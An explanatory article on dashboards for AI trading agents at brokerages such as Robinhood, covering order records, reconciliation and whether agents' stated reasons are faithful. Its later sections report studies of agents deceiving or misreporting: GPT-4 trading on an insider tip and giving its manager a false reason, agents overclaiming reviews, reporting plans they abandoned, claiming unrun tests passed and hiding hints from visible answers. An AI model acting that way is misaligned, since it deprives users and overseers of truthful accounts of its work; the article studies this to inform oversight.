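# Dashboards for AI trading agents: what they show users, and whether seeing gives understanding and control

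## What a trading agent's dashboard is for

A trading agent is software built on a language model. It chooses and places orders in financial markets for a user, with or without the user approving each one. In spring 2026, retail brokerages, the firms through which ordinary people buy stocks, began letting these agents trade with customers' money. The customer follows the agent on a dashboard, the screens and alerts that show its activity and let the customer intervene.

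When an agent buys a stock, a customer of the US brokerage Robinhood sees fairly little: a phone notification, a new line in the app's activity feed, and a profit figure that then moves with the stock's price. Robinhood (2026) described these features, along with a button that disconnects the agent, when it opened its platform to outside agents in May. Someone who buys a stock by hand sees much the same things afterwards, but they chose the stock, the amount and the moment, so the screen only confirms what they already know. When an agent makes the purchase, the customer may first learn of it from the notification. The dashboard then has to provide the knowledge that customers used to have from making the decision themselves.

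### From instruction to screen

An instruction to a trading agent can be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock," an example from a demonstration of Robinhood's software that Roberts (2026) describes in the Fortune article *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. A customer could type this into an outside AI application, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that they have connected to the brokerage. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* defines as an open standard that lets AI agents connect to external apps and services.

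The brokerage runs a server that offers a set of operations, which programmers call tools. The language model cannot access the account directly. It produces text, some of which is a request to run a named tool with particular values, known as a tool call. The AI application sends this request to the brokerage's server and returns the server's answer to the model as more text.

In mid-2026, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools. For the Ford purchase, an agent might use one to find the ticker symbol, another to get the current price, a third to check that Robinhood sells fractions of a share, and a fourth to see how much cash is available. It can then simulate the order to check for warnings before calling the tool that places it. The model chooses each call based on the results so far rather than following a script, so the same instruction may take a handful of calls one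 day and many more on another.

The last call creates an order, which is an instruction to the brokerage to buy or sell something on stated terms. The brokerage sends the order to a market, and when someone takes the other side, the order becomes an execution, a completed trade at an actual price. That price may differ from the one the agent looked up, and an order with a price limit may wait for hours or never execute. After the execution, the customer has a position, which is the shares held and what they cost. Profit and loss (P&L) is the difference between what the positions cost and what they are now worth or have sold for. If Ford traded at $12.50, $200 would buy 16 shares, and a rise to $12.75 would appear on the screen as a $4 profit, though only on paper until the agent sold the shares.

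The customer can then learn about the purchase from both the brokerage and the agent. The brokerage sends a notification and lists the order in the Activity section of the account. Its report comes from its own books and includes the price, but the brokerage can execute an order without knowing the reason for it. The agent can call a tool that returns the order's status, then write to the customer in the chat. Its reply may include a reason, but a language model composed it, and the reply is only as good as the model's use of the server's answers. With an outside agent, the conversation is in the AI company's application, while the orders are in the brokerage's.

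As instructions get looser, customers depend more on the dashboard but learn less from a bare line in its activity feed. One sample instruction in the *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of an invented stock, ROAR, every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. A customer who sees a $100 purchase in the feed can check it against this rule. If ROAR fell from $50 to $48.90, a drop of 2.2%, the agent followed the instruction. Another sample asks the agent to read news and industry reports and put together a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The feed may then show a company the customer has never heard of, and the instruction gives them almost nothing to compare it with.

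### The products

Public, a US brokerage, launched its agents in March 2026. According to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026), Robinhood had about 27 million funded customers when it followed on May 27 with Agentic Trading, its connection for outside agents.

Robinhood lets an agent trade only with the money in an agentic account, a separate brokerage account that starts empty and that the customer chooses to fund. Legally, it is an ordinary self-directed individual account, and it counts toward the limit of ten such accounts per customer. Keeping it separate also makes the agent's profit figure easier to read, because the agent's gains and losses aren't mixed with those of the customer's other holdings. However, according to the Robinhood overview, an outside agent can read the positions, balances, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood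 accounts.

At launch, agents could trade only stocks. By November they could also buy options and cryptocurrency, according to Finder, a comparison site that takes payment from some of the firms it covers. Options are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a set price. Agents still could not place options orders that combine several contracts, or trade futures or event contracts (bets on whether something will happen).

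Connecting an outside agent suited people who already used AI tools and did not mind some setup, which included having to open the agentic account in a desktop browser. Robinhood (2026) announced a simpler product, Robinhood Agents, on September 29. The customer names an agent, opens an agentic account, picks a language model and gives instructions in a chat inside the Robinhood app. The demonstration Roberts described offered two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The main change to the dashboard is that the conversation and the account are now in the same app. According to Robinhood's product page, customers can also follow their outside agents there, alongside any in-app agents. Trade approval is on by default in the in-app product, so each order waits for the customer's consent unless the customer changes the setting.

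Robinhood Agents launched sometime between September 29 and October 27, but reports conflict on when customers could actually use it. Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access "starting this week". In its own announcement the same day, Robinhood said both that the experience "now lives right inside the Robinhood app" and that it was "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The word "eligible" makes it doubtful that every customer got access at once. On the October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that agentic trading now worked directly in the app, without outside tools, though he called the in-app features early. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of the call, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Looks Beyond Crypto to Banking and Agentic Trading* (2026) includes agents among its main subjects. At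 the end of October, Robinhood was inviting visitors to its product page to scan a code and get started on their phones.

One advertised feature was still missing. Loops are standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold. Roberts listed them among the demonstrated agent's abilities, but Robinhood described them as "coming soon" in September and at the end of October, as did Finder's guide in November. The delay matters for the dashboard because customers are least likely to be watching an agent that trades on its own schedule, possibly overnight.

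Other firms offer something similar, though descriptions of their products do not always agree. Roberts listed Public, the trading platform eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as companies whose users can connect their own agents through MCP. According to Finder, Public keeps the AI inside its own app. Both could be right if Public offers both options, as Robinhood now does. Coinbase announced Coinbase for Agents in June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. Webull, another brokerage, also accepts outside agents, and Finder says it covers a wider range of assets than Robinhood, including futures and event contracts. Customers who connect an outside agent talk to it in someone else's application. The firm can display the orders it received, but it has the agent's reasons only if the agent or the customer passes them on.

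### How many people use them

Robinhood reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by September 29. That is about half of one percent of its customers. In November, Finder reported about 200,000, citing Robinhood. These counts may include accounts that are inactive or have no money in them.

Robinhood also said in the September announcement that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts restated this as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which is a much larger claim. Of the ten tools on the mid-2026 menu, eight only read information or simulate an order, one places orders, and one cancels them. An agent that checks a stock's price every minute makes hundreds of tool calls in a trading day and may buy nothing. The figure works out to about 200 calls a day per account, which is plausible for software that keeps looking things up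 but hard to believe as a count of trades.

Trading volume also suggests that agents do not make 30 million trades a day. Finder, citing Robinhood, reports that agentic accounts had produced more than $1.6 billion in notional trading volume, the face value of everything traded. At 30 million trades a day, a single month's trades would account for the full $1.6 billion at an average of less than $2 each. Robinhood's announcements do not give the number of trades, and the tool count cannot be used in its place.

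Tenev told investors in October that customers held over $250 million in agentic accounts. Robinhood held nearly $400 billion in customer assets, according to 金融界's report of the same call, so agentic accounts held less than 0.1% of the total. The average across 200,000 agentic accounts was about $1,250. Balances surely vary widely, but the average suggests that many customers are trying the product with small sums.

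A profit figure that covers only positions leaves out running costs, which matter more when the balance is small. Robinhood sells data subscriptions for its in-app agents, most of them at $10 a month after a free trial. On a balance of $1,250, one $10 subscription costs nearly 10% a year, so an agent could show an 8% gain while its owner lost money. Users also pay for the language model, except for GPT-6 Luna, which Robinhood made free until the end of 2026. Robinhood executives told Roberts that the charge for using a model would be negligible for most transactions.

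### Visibility, understanding and control

Robinhood presents the dashboard as a safeguard. In its May announcement, it wrote of "ensuring customers maintain oversight over their agents 24/7", but in the disclosures at the end it warned that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". These statements are more compatible than they seem, because "oversight" can mean several things, and a dashboard may provide one without the others.

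Visibility means the information is on the screen. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, so at least the fact that a trade took place is visible.

Understanding means being able to predict and judge the agent's actions from what is on the screen. A customer who understands an agent could say with fair accuracy what it would do if Ford fell 10% tomorrow, and could tell a sensible purchase from a misreading of the instruction. This requires much more than visibility. The customer with the ROAR rule needs almost no help from the dashboard, since they can predict the trades from the rule itself. But the customer who asked for little-known AI suppliers could read every line of the feed for a month and still be unable to guess the next purchase.

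Control means that the user can change the outcome in time. An alert about a completed purchase comes too late to prevent it, and disconnecting the agent stops further trades but doesn't undo the purchase. The user can sell the stock, but only at whatever price the market then offers. Trade approval comes before the order goes to the market, so it lets the user prevent the purchase, which an alert cannot do.

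Control does not require understanding, either. A customer can mistake a normal dip for a malfunction and disconnect the agent just before it would have sold a losing position. Another customer may understand the agent well enough to see from its last three bad trades that it is about to make a fourth, but be unable to stop it because they are in a meeting with their phone switched off.

Visibility, understanding and control need to be tested separately for each part of a dashboard: the record of trades, the agent's stated reasons, its track record, the risk figures, the controls, and the alerts and rankings. A good result on one test is weak evidence about the others. For example, the activity feed might list every order correctly, and a customer could still not know why the agent bought Ford.

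## The record of what the agent did

An activity feed is a list of orders. In a typical system, the brokerage keeps one entry for each order, with an ID number, the stock, the quantity, the price terms and a status. Whenever something happens to the order, the brokerage adds a timestamped event to the entry, and the app updates the line on the customer's screen. A customer who checks before a buy order is filled can mistakenly think the agent has already bought the shares.

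### One order from start to finish

Four of the ten tools on Robinhood's mid-2026 list handle orders. `review_equity_order` simulates an order and returns any warnings, `place_equity_order` submits it, `get_equity_orders` returns its status history, and `cancel_equity_order` cancels it if it is still open. The other six only look up information: `search`, `get_equity_quotes`, `get_equity_tradability`, `get_accounts`, `get_portfolio` and `get_equity_positions`.

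Suppose an agent tries to buy 16 shares of Ford with a limit of $12.50, the most it will pay per share. The times and prices here are invented.

| Time | What happens | State | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | The agent simulates the order | Simulated | Preview only: 16 shares, at most $200, nothing ordered |
| 10:02:09 | The agent places the order | Submitted | 16 shares ordered at up to $12.50, none bought |
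| 10:02:31 | A seller supplies 10 shares at $12.48 | Partly executed | 10 of 16 bought at $12.48, 6 still open |
| 10:09:47 | Another seller supplies 6 shares at $12.50 | Executed | 16 of 16 bought for $199.80, average price about $12.49 |

If the agent instead cancels the order at 10:05, the customer keeps the 10 shares already bought, which cost $124.80. "Cancelled" alone would suggest that nothing was bought, so the line should read "10 bought, 6 cancelled". A cancellation is only a request until the brokerage confirms it, and the last 6 shares may still be bought before then. If the brokerage rejects the order at 10:02:10, the screen should show the rejection and the reason, such as too little cash.

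Rejected orders are easy to leave out of a feed because they don't change the account. In *FIDES-Live*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models simulated money to trade at real market prices. In the stock-trading part, the models' valid proposals contained 168 orders. The system executed 63, rejected 100 because it had no current market prices, and rejected 5 for lack of cash. A feed that listed only executions would have left out 105 of the 168 orders and hidden the fault in the price data.

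Open orders can also lead the agent to place the same order twice. If it checks its holdings at 10:02:20, it will find no Ford shares and may order 16 more. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) describes a trading system whose account recorded 1,073 orders and 1,064 executions over 119 days. Its developers found that pending orders could lead to duplicate executions, so the software now stops a run if any order is pending.

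A lost reply can cause the same problem, since an agent that gets no reply may send its order again. ATL's *Live Trading with Robinhood* documents an outside system that connects agents to Robinhood accounts. To guard against this problem, the system allows only one live run per account at a time, and developers can attach a unique key to a request so that it is safe to repeat. The simplest protection for the customer is a dashboard that lists open orders next to the holdings.

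### Three accounts of the same trade

The broker's record consists of the orders, executions and balances in the brokerage's books. The trace is the step-by-step log of the agent's tool calls, their results and its written reasoning, kept by the software that runs the agent. The agent's own account is what it writes to the customer, such as "I bought 16 shares of Ford", and all three match when nothing has gone wrong.

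Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, rank evidence of what an agent did as an auditor would, from weakest to strongest: the agent's own account, internal logs, tests such as re-running the decision, and records from a broker, exchange or blockchain. In their invented example, an agent orders 2,000 Nvidia shares and later 1,000 more, and concludes that it owns 3,000. The broker filled only 800 of the second order, so the account holds 2,800. If the agent then decides to sell everything, it will try to sell 200 shares it doesn't have.

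Reconciliation catches this kind of error. It starts from the last agreed balances and applies every execution in the broker's record:

- cash after = cash before − cost of purchases + proceeds of sales − fees
- shares after = shares before + shares bought − shares sold

If the Ford account began with $1,000 and no shares, and the brokerage charges no fee, it should hold $875.20 and 10 shares after the partial execution. An agent that reports $800 and 16 shares has counted the order as complete.

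Tian and colleagues ran this check on 7,609 rounds of trading. In each round, one agent made a decision for one account. Cash and holdings matched the recorded executions every time. The same simulation executed the orders and kept the balances, so a match was more likely than it would be for a real customer, who has to compare records from separate companies.

The agents' reports were less reliable. After each round, the model had to report its cash, total account value, holdings and number of executed orders, and it was given the correct figures to do so. In the cryptocurrency part, 90.81% of the reports that could be scored passed. Most models had pass rates above 99%, but only 90 of DeepSeek V3.2's 628 reports passed, even though 620 of its 628 trading decisions were valid. Of the 668 failed reports across all models, 397 were unreadable, cut short or empty, and the other 271 were readable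 but failed the check on their contents.

The cash, account value and holdings in one DeepSeek report were correct, as was the statement in its written summary that no orders had executed. But the field for the number of executed orders contained a 2. In another round without orders, the same field contained 1,584,655,368. A dashboard that took its trade count from this field would have shown trades that never happened, and the 2 would have been much harder to spot as an error than the larger number.

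Agents can also act on events that their tools never reported. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button and claimed to see a confirmation message that did not appear in its tools' output. It then claimed to see the details of a confirmed reservation and created real calendar events from them. A trading agent that mistakenly treated a sale as complete could try to spend the proceeds.

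Even an agent that reports its trades correctly may misstate the work behind them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked their final reports against traces of their runs. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. These were document and code reviews, so the percentages may not apply to trading. But an agent asked to read the news on 40 companies before choosing five has a similar task, and the broker's record would not show whether it read about all 40 or only the first ten.

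The trace can settle that question, but it may contain the tool call as the model wrote it rather than the call that ran. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 47,828 commands from real coding sessions. Before execution, one widely used tool altered 12% of the commands that contained code, special characters or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. The rate of alteration for trades is probably much lower, because an order consists of only a ticker symbol and a few numbers. A customer can check for alterations by comparing the call in the trace with the order the brokerage received.

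The broker's record is the best evidence of what happened in the account, but it reveals little about what the customer wanted. If an agent mistakenly buys Ford twice, the record will correctly list two purchases. The broker's record is also harder to tamper with than the agent's internal trace. US rules require brokerages to store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or to keep a log from which they can recreate anything altered or deleted. As Ren and colleagues point out, those rules cover the firm's books but not the agent's trace. The company that runs the agent may delete the trace long before a customer thinks to ask for it.

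Order numbers are the easiest way to connect these sources. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends that any explanation written after a trade cite the order's number and a fingerprint of the stored data behind it. The customer can then confirm that the explanation refers to a real order, but not that it gives the true reason.

### What leaves no line in the feed

When an outside agent trades through Robinhood, the brokerage receives only the tool calls. It does not see the articles the agent read elsewhere or the trades it considered and dropped.

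ATL's system processes orders in several steps before any reach the brokerage. In each run, it reads the customer's portfolio and prompts a language model to propose orders. It then applies its own limits, which by default cap each order at $25. For example, it would cut a proposed order for 16 shares of Ford at $12.50 to 2 shares. It would also reject a proposal to sell a stock that the account does not hold. It then asks Robinhood to review the remaining orders and records them as skipped unless the operator has switched on execution. ATL's results panel lists what the model proposed, what the software rejected and why, and what it submitted. Robinhood's feed could at most include the submitted orders, so a customer who saw only the feed could see the purchase of 2 Ford shares but not the original proposal for 16.

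In its launch announcement, Robinhood made a broader promise that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and what it did. It also said that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. Robinhood can look up the tool calls that reached its server, but it did not explain how staff would see a request typed into another company's application. Unless the agent passes that request along, staff would presumably have to ask the customer for it.

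Robinhood can see much more when it runs the agent itself. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, states that the company logs all prompts, outputs, actions and the agent's memory (the notes it keeps between conversations). Terms for the public may differ. The contract lists compliance, debugging and product improvement as the purposes of these logs, and does not promise testers a copy. Testers can ask the agent to display its memory, but they must rely on the agent to reproduce it correctly.

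A feed can also miss what the agent reads. Robinhood lets an agent read the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, as well as watchlists (lists of stocks to follow) and saved market scans. If a customer puts $500 in the agentic account and keeps $80,000 in another, the agent can lose only the $500, but it can read the balances and order history of both accounts. Whatever it reads passes to the company that runs the model.

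Robinhood's help page says that all orders appear in the Activity section. Neither that page nor the company's launch announcement or product page says that the section also shows every time an agent reads account data. Every request to read an account goes through Robinhood's server, so the company could add a line such as "Agent viewed your retirement account, 9:14". Without one, a customer who wants to know what an outside agent looked at has to search the trace in the AI application, if that application keeps one and makes it available.

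The in-app agent can also make some changes outside the agentic account. The employee contract lists creating and renaming watchlists, and adding or removing stocks, among its functions. These changes don't move money, but a customer who picks stocks by hand from a watchlist could end up buying one that the agent added.

### From the full log to a single line

A full trace of a day's hundreds of tool calls is too long for most people to read, so dashboards condense it. Each layer of summary leaves out information that a customer may later need.

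AgentGUI, an open-source interface for watching long-running agents, shows each run in several layers (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026). An overview charts how long the agent spent on each activity. Below it, an activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool requests and their results. A console shows the commands that ran and what they returned, and a debug log records each call to the model with the amount of text processed.

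The overview leaves out the content of every step. For a trading agent, it might show twenty minutes of reading news and two seconds of placing an order, although only the order put money at risk. The activity feed shows the order and the text around it, but it is longer, and the user has to know roughly where to look. The console leaves out the reasoning, so it shows what the agent did but not what it was trying to do.

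Zhao and colleagues tested the design with eight people, who answered questions about traces of research tasks lasting 19 to 40 minutes. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing interface, though one very low score with the existing interface accounts for some of the difference in accuracy. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, so the gain came from how AgentGUI arranged it. Participants had guidance on where to find the answers, so the study tested how well they could look things up, which is easier than noticing an error nobody has mentioned.

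Condensed views can also stop matching the underlying log if the dashboard keeps its own copy of the data. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models trade options with simulated money, avoids this because its web interface reads the same files that the benchmark writes and later analyses, both during and after a run. The paper lists which recorded fields feed each view. The last column of this table adds what a user who looked only at that view would miss.

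| View | Recorded fields behind it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Prices and available option contracts at the time of the decision | What the agent made of them |
| News and events | News items and calendar entries, matched by time | Whether an item affected the decision |
| Agent's context and rationale | The information given to the agent and its written argument at each step | Whether an order followed, and at what price |
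| Orders and executions | Orders submitted, the result of the system's checks, and executions with price, quantity and fees | Why the agent wanted the trade |
| Portfolio and risk | Cash, holdings, borrowing and each option's sensitivity to market changes | The sequence of trades that led there |
| Performance | Return, drawdown (the fall from the account's highest value), win rate and exposure, calculated from the portfolio's history | The individual orders and the reasons for them |

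Shared files keep the screen consistent with the log, but they cannot correct a mistake in the log. LiveOption holds every record in the table because it both runs the agent and acts as the broker. A retail brokerage such as Robinhood would usually lack the context and rationale for an outside agent's trades.

The profit line is the most condensed view, and it can look nearly identical for quite different trading histories. *Inside the Trading Loop* compares a trading system's actual account with its developers' reconstruction of the system's past decisions. Daily returns matched closely over 98 days, with a correlation of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect match. But over an 83-day period of daily trading, the reconstruction reproduced only 77% of the account's trades, counting trades as matched if they had the same stock, direction and day. Someone comparing the two return charts could easily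 have missed this difference.

### Screens that show invented trades

A dashboard can also display trades that never took place, with a broker that doesn't exist. In 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, sued Mirror Trading International, a South African company that told customers a software "bot" was trading currencies for them. According to the CFTC, the company took in more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin, some of it from at least 23,000 people in the United States. The CFTC accused it of issuing fictitious account statements and inventing the broker that supposedly handled the trades. In 2023, a federal court ordered its chief executive, Cornelius Steynberg, to pay more than $1.7 billion in restitution. In January 2024, the CFTC published a warning titled *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*.

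The scheme predates today's trading agents but would work just as well with one. Invented profits are easy to display, and a chat window that explained each invented trade would make the profits more convincing.

A genuine broker statement is good protection if the customer gets it directly from the broker. A screenshot or PDF from the person selling the agent proves little, since both are easy to forge. US customers can look up a brokerage in BrokerCheck, a free database run by the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, and then log in through the firm's own website. A small successful withdrawal is weaker evidence, because frauds often pay early withdrawals to attract larger deposits.

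The statement can confirm the executions, fees and balances in one account, but not that an agent chose the trades or that the seller has no other accounts that lost money.

Some cryptocurrency trades can be checked on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. Ren and colleagues count such records among the strongest evidence available, and cite Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. A blockchain can confirm which trades an address made and when. It doesn't include trades that an exchange records only in its private books, because in that case only deposits and withdrawals reach the blockchain. It also doesn't show who controls an address, so a fraudster can present a stranger's profitable account as an agent's work. Customers can ask the seller to sign a message with the address's private key, which proves that the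 seller controls the address but not that software made the trading decisions.

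## The explanation of why the agent traded

A customer who sees that an agent bought Ford shares can ask why, and the agent will usually give a fluent reason. Some dashboards automatically display a reason beside each trade. Language models can write convincingly about a company whether or not the text describes what led to the order, so how much the customer can learn from a reason depends largely on where the text came from.

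### Where the reason comes from

The reason given for a trade is easiest to trust when it is a rule that the customer wrote and ordinary software checks. For the instruction to buy ROAR after a 2% drop, the panel could show the rule and the two prices that triggered it. This reason would be false only if the price data or the software were faulty.

Looser rules leave more for the model to decide. Robinhood's announcement of Loops, its standing instructions for agents, did not specify whether software or the language model decides when a condition is met. But if the rule is to buy when Ford's outlook improves, the model has to judge the outlook, and a panel that shows only the rule omits that judgment.

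Other systems make the model write a reason with each order. In Alpha Arena, a real-money contest, each response contained a trade, its size, a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan, according to Ren and colleagues. Each part of a language model's response can depend only on the parts before it, so a justification can influence the trade only if the model writes it first. The customer sees no difference, because the justification arrives before the order executes in either case.

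Many current models also write a chain of thought, a long working text that precedes the answer. Reading it is the closest a customer can get to watching the model decide. But some trading models are trained with rewards for profitable trades, and Ren and colleagues note that these rewards shape the chain of thought too, so it is not a record of how the model decided. The AI company may show only a summary, which can omit the reasoning that mattered.

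An explanation written after the trade is easy to get but is weak evidence of why the agent traded. If the customer asks on Thursday about Tuesday's purchase, the model rereads the conversation and writes an explanation that fits it. If the conversation no longer includes Tuesday's reasoning, the model has little more evidence of the cause than a stranger reading the same messages would. It may also have data showing that Ford's share price has since risen, and could cite a product launch it never looked up before the trade.

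### Testing whether a reason is faithful

Faithfulness is how closely a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. A reason can be accurate about the company and still be unfaithful. Suppose a customer mentions that a friend expects Ford's stock to jump, and the agent buys Ford and cites growing truck sales. Truck sales may be growing, but the reason is unfaithful if the agent would not have bought without the friend's opinion.

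Researchers test for this by changing one input. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the model's text mentions it:

- faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with six kinds of hint. These included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and information it should not have had. Hints swayed 10,276 answers. The share of those answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the reasoning acknowledged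 the professor's opinion in 53.9% of the answers it swayed, and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

Chen and colleagues had tested two models with the same kinds of hint in 2025, and found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Small differences between such figures mean little, because three methods of judging Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

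These rates describe the chain of thought, which a customer may never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the chain of thought with the visible answer in 10,506 cases from the same experiment.

| Where words referring to the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

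The reasoning mentioned the hint in almost nine out of ten of these cases, and the answers mentioned it in a third. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score for its reasoning, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer in 92.5% of its cases. Which text a dashboard displays can matter as much as which model it uses.

The percentages are approximate because Young searched for keywords. The search would miss a paraphrased acknowledgment, and it could wrongly count a common word such as "source" or "pattern" as one. The cases also include every answer that matched the hint's wrong option, some of which the models might have given without the hint.

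In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested models by changing the reasoning instead of the question. As Young recounts, they cut chains of thought short or corrupted them, and found that models could still reach correct answers. In 2026, Boppana and colleagues examined models' internal activity and found that models often settled on an answer early and then kept writing. The text can still help a customer. If it mentions a rumor, the customer can investigate that rumor, even if the text played little part in the decision.

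Customers can't easily look up how faithful their agent's model is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run Robinhood's in-app agents, each report some tests but use different methods, so customers have no common score for comparing, say, GPT-6 Luna with Opus 4.8. A common test is feasible, since an outside team, Mayne and colleagues, has evaluated 18 frontier models.

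### Reasons compared with trades

A trading decision can involve far more inputs than a multiple-choice question. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found some evidence that agents respond to current markets. It measured how results would have changed if the agents' decisions had taken effect several days late. Longer delays led to worse results, which should not happen if the decisions were random. However, the agents may have been responding to something other than what they cited.

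Tests of the explanations themselves are less encouraging. In a 2025 study by AlMarri and colleagues, models classified financial data and explained which inputs had mattered. Their explanations did not match SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the answer. In 2026, Hu and Zhao gave models reports that contained analysts' ratings, and the models largely copied the ratings, even when they were fake.

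Some influences on a trade come from the model itself rather than from anything it reads. Ren and colleagues, who review both of these studies, also describe a 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which most models preferred technology stocks and large companies. An agent might buy Nvidia because of that preference but cite the company's sales growth. A customer could hardly detect the preference from one purchase but might notice it after fifty.

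Even a faithful reason can support a poor trade. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that strongly backed pairs of stocks that tend to move together, giving company-specific reasons for each. If an agent bought two chipmakers this way, both explanations could be sensible, but the customer would have made nearly the same bet twice. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), several models discussed a portfolio before choosing it. Longer debates could lower returns even when the reasoning got the highest possible quality score, because the models tended to drift into agreement.

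### Abandoned plans and the reports that follow

An agent that works overnight may leave its owner a report in the morning. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

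A report this short isn't necessarily a problem for a trading agent, since users don't need a sentence about each of 300 price checks. A more worrying finding is that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan.

To see how the reports handled these changes, the researchers reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six action types, such as reading files and running commands. They then calculated a repair index:

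- repair index = (report steps that match the plan − report steps that match the log) ÷ all report steps

Steps count as matching only if they occur in the same order. If a report implies four steps, of which three match the plan and two match the log, the index is 0.25. A positive index means the report is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did.

The median was zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). Customers would have trouble spotting this, because the report describes what they expected to happen. For example, a trading agent might plan to read three companies' filings, read one, and then report a purchase made "after reviewing the filings".

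Some coding agents claimed results without taking the necessary action. One wrote "All tests pass" in a session where it never ran the tests. The study could not establish how common such claims were. A language model judged them and found support in the log for 67% of a sample, but human annotators found support for only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. All the sessions involved programming, and most used the same coding tool, so the rates for trading could be quite different.

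### The insider-trading simulation

The best-known case of a trading agent misreporting its reasons comes from a 2023 simulation by Scheurer and colleagues. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trading agent under pressure and gave it an insider tip, confidential information that traders may not legally use. Ren and colleagues recount that GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a false reason. Even the strongest instruction against illegal trading did not quite eliminate it.

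The researchers could tell the reason was false because they had planted the tip. A manager with only the report and the broker's record would have seen nothing unusual in the purchase or the explanation.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results do not show how current models would behave. Ren and colleagues' November 2026 survey describes no rerun of the simulation with newer models, but it covers related tests. ReguSim, a 2026 simulation by Luo, Jiang and colleagues, recorded what agents said separately from the orders they attempted. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not necessarily place compliant orders. In Alpha Arena, one test found that a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

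The hint experiments offer another parallel. One kind of hint gave models information they were not supposed to have. In 62.7% of the cases in which a model followed such a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. Young suspects this is a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to keep anything that looks suspicious out of that answer. Either way, the customer sees a reason that omits the one fact that would have made them stop the trade.

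### Losses, doubts and objections

Clients expect good human brokers to call when an investment goes badly, admit when they are unsure, and warn them about a foolish order. A trading agent may not do any of this unless its developer or owner asks it to.

The profit figure on the dashboard shows a loss whether or not the agent mentions it, but the agent's weekly summary could describe three winning trades at length and skip a fourth that lost money. There is little direct evidence on how often agents volunteer losses. In the coding study, only 5.3% of the claims in the agents' reports were about something the agent had not done, which hints that agents seldom report bad news in general. A trading customer needs to know, for example, that the agent planned to sell before the market closed and did not. It is safest for the dashboard to take losses from the broker's record and show them beside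 the agent's message.

Agents state their confidence more readily, but the numbers are unreliable. When a well-calibrated agent makes predictions with 90% confidence, about nine in ten come true. Ren and colleagues describe KalshiBench, a test in which leading models answered prediction-market questions whose outcomes became known only after the models were trained. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made calibration worse. Stated confidence did not track performance in Alpha Arena either. A user therefore learns little from a "90% confident" label on a trade unless the dashboard also shows how often the agent's earlier 90% predictions were right. Letting agents decline to predict may help. In another study, FinAbstain, agents that could abstain when evidence was thin made more accurate forecasts when they did predict.

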